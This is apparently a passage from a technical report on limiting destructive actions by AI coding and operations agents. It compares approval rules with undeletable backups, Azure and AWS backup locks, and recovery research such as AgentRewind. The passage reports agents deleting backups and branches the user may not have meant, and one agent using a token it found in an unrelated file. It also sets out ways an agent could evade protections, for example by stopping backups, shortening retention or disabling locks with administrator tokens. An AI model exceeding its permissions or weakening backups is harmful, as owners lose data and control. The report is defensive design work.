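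Developers in the survey who inspect diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands. The survey can't show that the diffs caused this, but it makes sense to show people the effect of a command as well as its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. A prompt that says "this drops two commits by a colleague" is much harder to approve by reflex than one that shows only `git push --force`.

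### Why "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push

A user who asks an agent to "clean up the repo" has given it a goal without saying how to reach it. The agent could delete temporary files, remove local branches that are already merged, or reformat the code, and none of these requires a force push. If the agent force-pushes anyway, it has made that choice itself, and the user may not know that a force push was an option.

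In an Anthropic example adapted from the incident log mentioned earlier, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete server branches that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only those on their own machine. Anthropic's classifier is supposed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it.

Anthropic accepts "force-push this branch" as authorization because it names both the operation and its target. But the user may not know that a colleague added two commits to the branch an hour ago. Consent to a command covers the losses the user could reasonably expect, which don't include commits they didn't know about. If the gate detects such commits, it should require new approval.

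### Four rules for approval

Which person or program should approve depends on the task. Once the gate has saved the old tip, an agent can tidy its user's branch without asking. For a leaked file that nobody can revoke, the repository's owner should request the exact rewrite and an administrator should confirm it. Erasing personal data early from a backup needs approval from someone who knows the legal exceptions. A person needs to approve the schedule for expiring snapshots, but software can then follow it.

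The table shows how each rule would work if it were the only one.

| Rule | Tidying a branch | Removing a leaked password | Erasing personal data | Expiring snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without exception | Blocks daily work | Costs little if revoking the password is enough | Fails if no person can do it by the deadline | Copies pile up unless the storage service expires them |
| A request naming the exact action | Works if the user knows whose commits will go | May miss clones and forks | The user may name a whole backup when one record would do | "Older than 90 days" may include the last good copy |
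| A second person | Slow, and a solo programmer has nobody to ask | Works well after revocation | Works well if that person knows the law | Suits a change of schedule, but not every deletion |
| A waiting period | Pointless before the push, useful before erasure | Prolongs the exposure if nobody can revoke the data | Must fit the legal deadline | Works well unless the disk is full |

**Refusal without exception** is the only one of the four that no argument from an agent or a careless user can override. It binds only the agent, and the owner can still run the command by hand, so it suits actions that agents almost never need, such as deleting the last working copy or pruning every unreachable commit at once.

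Refusal is a poor rule for routine actions, because people loosen their settings to escape it. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Refusing every force push would give users another reason to loosen their settings.

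Accepting **a request that names the exact action** as approval adds almost no delay, since the user has already typed it. This fails when the user and the agent share a mistaken belief, as when Grigorev agreed to `terraform destroy`. The gate should therefore list the commits or snapshots the action will destroy, including the dates the snapshots cover.

An approval should also apply only to the action it was given for. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. For example, a user who approved three force pushes to their own branch hasn't agreed to one on `main`.

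**A second reviewer** helps only if that person looks at something the first did not. If two reviewers each stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and erred independently, together they would stop about 25%. Two reviewers who read the same misleading summary would stop fewer.

GitHub's procedure for organizations that host its software themselves is a better model. The owner counts the pull requests that the rewrite will damage and sends the number to the site administrator, who uses it to check that the owner understands the effects. The administrator then runs the cleanup that erases the old commits from the server. The owner can also abandon the rewrite without harm until the force push, so it is natural to ask for a second opinion before then.

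For personal data, the second person has to decide whether the erasure request is valid. The ICO gives the example of a former employee who asks an employer to erase everything, when the employer is legally required to keep salary details for the tax authority. An agent that simply obeyed would destroy those details.

**A waiting period** gives someone time to notice a mistake, and it works best between hiding data and erasing it. The user gets a tidy branch or a shorter list of snapshots immediately, and the old data remains for another week. One organization in the EDPB report uses a tool that moves expired personal data to a separate system that employees can't reach, then erases it permanently a month later.

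Legal deadlines limit the wait. Under UK rules, an organization that receives an erasure request on 3 September normally has until 3 October to respond, so an agent with a 14-day wait would have to start the wait by 19 September to erase the live data in time. The organization can take up to two months longer if the request is complex. It can often erase backups on their own schedule, but probably not under the stricter Polish reading.

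Waiting also fails when a disk is nearly full, the situation that most often leads an agent to delete a backup, because data that the agent has only hidden still takes up space. The agent can instead ask for permission to erase one named duplicate, or for more storage, which is usually cheap for a few days. The waiting period protects nothing if nobody hears about the deletion until the period ends, so the gate should notify the owner when it begins and list what will be deleted.

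## Can storage that the agent cannot delete replace the special tier?

Every approval rule depends on a person or a program judging an action correctly. A rival view is that owners should stop grading commands and instead keep a copy that the agent cannot delete. If an approval gate misclassified a command or never received it, the owner could still restore the data. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) makes this argument for the data company's own backups, which no user, role, agent or account administrator can alter or delete. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, so a backup that it can delete with those permissions is a poor last resort.

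Snowflake sells the kind of storage it recommends, but its argument is sound. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in one test, whereas a storage service that blocks every deletion before the retention period ends doesn't have to identify the dangerous ones. Owners can get this protection in several ways, but each leaves some destructive actions possible.

### Separate credentials

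The simplest method is to keep backups in a second account that the agent has no credential for. It works best when the second account fetches the data:

1. The owner opens a backup account and keeps its credentials away from the agent.
2. The main account lets the backup account read the database and do nothing else.
3. Every night, a program in the backup account copies the database.
4. After a loss, a person with access to the backup account restores a copy.

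If the main account sends the copies instead, it needs permission to write to the backup account, and on many services that permission also allows overwriting older copies.

An agent in the main account can't alter or delete the old copies, whatever command it runs. But it can stop new copies from arriving by withdrawing the permission to read the database. The separation also fails if the agent finds the second credential, just as the PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file.

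### Soft delete with a fixed delay

Soft delete protects much less if the agent can cut short the delay before permanent deletion. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* recommends that no customer account be able to erase or overwrite soft-deleted backups. The guidance is about attackers, but an agent with a customer's credentials has the same powers.

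A short deletion delay can expire over a weekend. With a 48-hour delay like Railway's, anything an agent deletes on Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening, before anyone returns to the office.

Amazon S3 can keep a file version protected for a set period after someone lifts a hold on it. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* gives the example of a version with a hold and a one-year duration. If someone lifts the hold on 1 January 2027, the version stays protected until 1 January 2028. If S3 has already calculated an end date, shortening the duration while the hold is on doesn't make that date earlier.

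NCSC also advises keeping backups for a fixed time rather than a fixed number of backups. Suppose a system keeps only the last seven backups. If an agent corrupts a table and then makes a new backup after each of seven failed repairs, the system discards every good copy, even though the agent never issued a delete command.

### Immutable storage

Immutable storage refuses deletion until a set date. AWS Backup, which keeps backups in containers called vaults, offers two kinds of lock. In governance mode, anyone with sufficient permissions can remove the lock. Compliance mode is stricter, and according to AWS it works like this:

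1. An administrator locks the vault and chooses a grace period of at least three days.
2. AWS immediately starts refusing requests to delete the vault's backups or change how long they last.
3. During the grace period, an administrator can still remove the lock.
4. After that, nobody can remove it while the vault contains backups, including AWS and the account's root user (its most powerful login).
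5. Each backup expires at the end of the retention period chosen when AWS created it.

S3's Object Lock offers the same two modes for individual file versions. In governance mode, erasing a protected version requires a special permission and an extra line in the request. AWS's web console adds that line by default, so an agent controlling an administrator's logged-in browser might not notice that the version was protected. In either mode, an ordinary delete can still hide a file from the programs that use it, which can cause an outage even though the data is preserved.

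The owner of an "immutable" backup therefore needs to know the lock's mode and the agent's permissions to tell whether the agent can delete it.

### Branch protection

A Git server can protect history in a similar way. `receive.denyNonFastForwards` makes the server reject force pushes that would drop commits, and `receive.denyDeletes` makes it reject branch deletions. In the earlier example, commits B and C would stay on `main` even if the agent used `--force`. Hosting services such as GitHub let administrators apply similar rules to chosen branches.

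Protecting every branch would block routine cleanup, so teams often protect only `main` and a few release branches. Force pushes can still drop work from the other branches. The server also can't protect unpushed commits, and an agent with an administrator's token can turn the protection off.

### Cloud backup services already have a special tier

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, lets customers require a second person's permission for certain backup operations. When Microsoft released this feature for general use in July 2022, Raghuvanshi (2022), in *Azure Backup*, described a critical operation as one that could lead to loss of backup data. This description is close to the definition of a recovery-destroying action and predates all the dated schemes in the survey above by more than three years.

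Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* lists eight critical operations. Customers can exempt six of them from multi-user authorization, but not the two that Microsoft marks as mandatory.

| Critical operation | What it does | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Disable soft delete or security features | Removes the delay before permanent deletion | Yes |
| Remove multi-user authorization | Removes the need for a second person | Yes |
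| Delete protection | Stops backups and deletes the existing ones | No |
| Modify protection | Moves data to a policy with shorter retention or less frequent backups | No |
| Modify policy | Shortens retention or makes backups less frequent | No |
| Get backup security PIN | Changes the PIN for Microsoft's backup program on customers' own machines | No |
| Stop backup and retain data | Ends future backups and keeps existing ones | No |
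| Disable immutability | Turns off the vault's immutability setting | No |

Only one of the eight actions on Microsoft's list directly deletes stored backups. Most of the others weaken future protection, and none of the 15 agent schemes lists actions of that kind. Microsoft's list also omits deleting an encryption key.

The approval works through a separate object called a Resource Guard, which a security administrator owns:

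1. The backup administrator asks the security administrator for a role on the guard.
2. The security administrator grants the role temporarily.
3. The backup administrator sends the request, and Azure checks for permission on the guard.
4. The security administrator withdraws the role, or a tool does so after a set time.

Microsoft says the protection is strongest when the guard and the backups belong to separate tenants, each with its own directory of users. It fails if the backup administrator already has a role on the guard that permits these operations.

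The role covers critical operations in general, so the second person seems to approve a period of access instead of one request. An agent using the backup administrator's account during that period could delete a different backup from the one the two people discussed.

The guard doesn't cover actions on the live data, so an administrator might be able to delete a production database without help but need a colleague's help to shorten its backup retention. This is only weak evidence that Microsoft considers shortening retention worse, because a backup product naturally protects backups. But it does show that a provider can define such a category and enforce it without inferring the user's intentions.

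AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes a different use of group approval, in which a team votes on whether a separate recovery account may access a vault's backups. The team also votes on any request to detach it from the vault. Since May 2026, each approver must also enter a six-digit code sent by email (AWS, 2026).

The approval team is useful when the owner has lost control of the account. AWS describes an attacker who takes over the root login of an account with locked backups. The backups survive, but without the team the owner needs AWS Support to regain access.

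Azure's feature still sorts operations into ordinary and critical ones, so it keeps the special tier. The storage service, rather than the agent's gate, enforces that tier.

### A test that destroyed the backups too

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether backups could repair an agent's memory, instructions and settings after an attacker had taken control of the agent. An agent can leave these files in the same state by accident, so the recovery results also matter for ordinary mistakes.

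The first version of the study covered eight kinds of damage:

- a deleted memory file
- a false line added to a memory file
- a rewritten instruction file
- a deleted instruction file
- a change of at most four bytes to an instruction file
- a line added to an instruction file
- a changed line in a settings file
- a settings file that the agent could no longer read

Restoring a backup repaired the damage in all 640 simulated cases, which combined the eight kinds of damage with different workloads, task orders and backup intervals. In another 80 cases, the attack deleted both a memory file and the backup folder. None of these recovered, which the simulation's design guaranteed.

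The revised version compared backups that the agent's own user account could write to with backups under a separate account. Both repaired ordinary damage, but only those under the separate account survived when the attack also targeted the backups. This result is almost true by definition, since the agent had no permission to write to those copies, but the test is still a useful check that the separation worked on a real Linux system.

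Each restore also discards legitimate work done since the backup. In the revised version, the test's design fixed this loss at one legitimate update for each of the eight restores. The first version varied the interval between backups, and the loss was again the same for all eight kinds of damage. For an agent doing operations work, a restore lost an average of 4 updates with a backup every 5 events, and 35 with a backup every 60 events.

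How much would be lost by restoring an earlier state depends on the agent's job. In 236 ordinary sessions, Chen and colleagues counted how many of these files, or groups of files, the agent changed. The average per session was 0.15 for coding, 0.83 for research, 0.74 for general assistance and 2.09 for operations. Restoring the state from before the last session would therefore usually lose none of a coding agent's changes to its memory or settings, but it could lose two sets of changes for an operations agent.

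The first version also simulated locking the live files instead of copying them. Locking all of them blocked every attack and every legitimate update. Locking only the instructions and settings blocked 14 of the 23 attack types, but just 11% of the operations agent's workload still succeeded. An owner can make backups immutable because nobody needs to edit them, but an agent needs to edit the files it works on.

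In these tests, somebody had already detected the damage and knew which backup was clean. Chen and colleagues point out that in practice the latest backup may contain the same corruption, while an older one may be out of date.

### Rewinding the agent's workspace

*AgentRewind* lets an agent recover from mistakes while it is still working. The system saves the workspace files and the agent's conversation so far around every model call and tool call. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier moment and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and conversation from that moment, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

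The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, running each strategy three times. The table shows the average share of tasks completed.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

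These results support recovery over gating, at least for completing tasks, but the test didn't measure how much harm each strategy prevented. With GPT-5.4, the reviewing model nearly halved the completion rate, probably because it blocked actions the tasks needed. The reviewer had only four billion parameters, so a better one might reduce completion less.

Restoring the conversation but not the files left the agent with a history that no longer matched its files. In this condition, GPT-5.4 completed only 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than when it continued without restoring either.

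The agents also had help that ordinary users may not be able to give. After each failed submission, a checking program reported the first requirement the agent had failed. An agent that quietly deletes a backup during real work gets no such message and has no reason to rewind.

The system's handling of Git leaves a larger gap. Its snapshots skip everything inside `.git` folders. The system separately copies `.git` folders that are in subfolders, but not one at the top of the workspace. If the agent prunes commits from a repository at the top level, a rewind can't bring them back.

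Few of the test tasks had a repository there, but many real projects probably do, because programmers commonly start a coding agent in the top folder of a repository. The snapshots also leave out `.env` files, which often contain passwords and settings. Programmers usually keep these files out of Git as well, so a deleted `.env` file may have no copy in either place.

One test task shows why the history matters. The agent had to remove leaked passwords from a repository and rescue colleagues' commits that no branch pointed to any more. Pruning the repository before putting those commits back on a branch destroyed them. The repository was in a subfolder, so a rewind could restore it.

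### Cost and the duty to erase

AWS charges nothing extra for a vault lock, but the owner must pay to store each backup until it expires. Suppose a 1,000 GB database changes by 20 GB a day and has daily incremental backups. Keeping 30 days of backups takes about 1,580 GB, and keeping a year of them takes about 8,280 GB.

A lock can also make a backup's mistaken settings permanent. In AWS re:Post's *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a user asks how to remove a backup they accidentally set to last forever in a locked vault. A reply says nobody can change it. An agent could make the same mistake, so a gate for a locked vault should check for unusually long retention periods as well as short ones. AWS lets the owner set a maximum retention period, and backup jobs that exceed it fail.

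The law may require an organization to erase personal data in a locked backup. With a 30-day lock, the organization can often follow the ICO's approach and put the data "beyond use" until the backup expires. A seven-year lock is much harder to justify, and any lock may conflict with the stricter Polish reading of the law.

One way around this is to encrypt each person's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the person asks for erasure. But an agent that handles these requests needs permission to delete keys, and deleting the wrong one makes somebody else's records unreadable in every backup.

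### Missing data and failed restores

Protected storage can restore only the data that was copied to it. If an agent deletes an hourly snapshot and then the database, a locked nightly copy limits the loss but can still miss most of a day's work.

A lock also preserves broken backups, so owners still need to test restores. A restore can fail for administrative reasons too. AWS lets users disable a machine image, which blocks restoring it, even from a locked vault, until an administrator enables it again. The administrator must first work out why the restore failed.

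### Who can change the protection?

Most of these protections depend on a setting that somebody can change. Even after its grace period ends, a compliance-mode lock can't protect backups if somebody closes the AWS account. AWS deletes the vault's contents 90 days later unless the owner has reopened the account.

An agent can also stop new backups from reaching a locked vault without changing the lock. Suppose the vault requires backups to be kept for at least seven days, and an agent trying to save money on storage sets the nightly job to keep them for three. According to AWS, jobs with a retention period below the vault's minimum fail. The vault would then receive no new backups. The existing ones would remain safe until they expire, so an administrator who checks only the lock would find nothing wrong.

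NCSC recommends alerts for events such as mass deletion requests, backups stopping, and changes to retention periods, encryption policies or administrator accounts. It wants these alerts sent even if the attempt fails. It also recommends requiring extra authorization for significant changes, which amounts to another special tier.

### What a gate still has to catch

Strong protection makes some gate rules unnecessary. If the server rejects force pushes to `main`, the gate doesn't need to check them. If a vault is in compliance mode and its grace period is over, an agent's request to delete a backup from it fails. Deleting an ordinary snapshot is also much less risky when a recent, tested copy is in another account, because each independent copy sharply lowers the expected loss from deleting another.

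These actions remain:

| Action | Why protected storage doesn't prevent the loss | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a backup job or making it fail | Old copies expire and no new ones arrive | Require approval and a restart date |
| Shortening retention for future backups | Locks protect only the copies already made | Compare the new period with how late people discover errors |
| Turning off soft delete, a removable lock or branch protection | The agent may have an administrator's permissions | Require a second person |
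| Deleting an encryption key | The backups survive but nobody can read them | Find every copy that depends on the key |
| Pruning local Git history | Commits that nobody pushed have no copy on the server | Save the commits elsewhere first |
| Deleting a snapshot newer than the last protected copy | The protected copy lacks the latest work | Make a new protected copy first, and check whether the old snapshot predates an error |
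| Closing the cloud account | Even locked backups disappear after 90 days | Refuse |

The first three rows closely match Microsoft's list. Protected storage therefore makes the special tier smaller and changes what belongs in it. Deleting one backup among several can move to a lower tier, while changing backup settings stays near the top, even though it looks less destructive.

Many individuals and small businesses have no protected copy, so the argument for the full tier still applies to them. Because a gate often cannot list protected copies, the safer default is to apply the full tier until the owner has named them and restored one.
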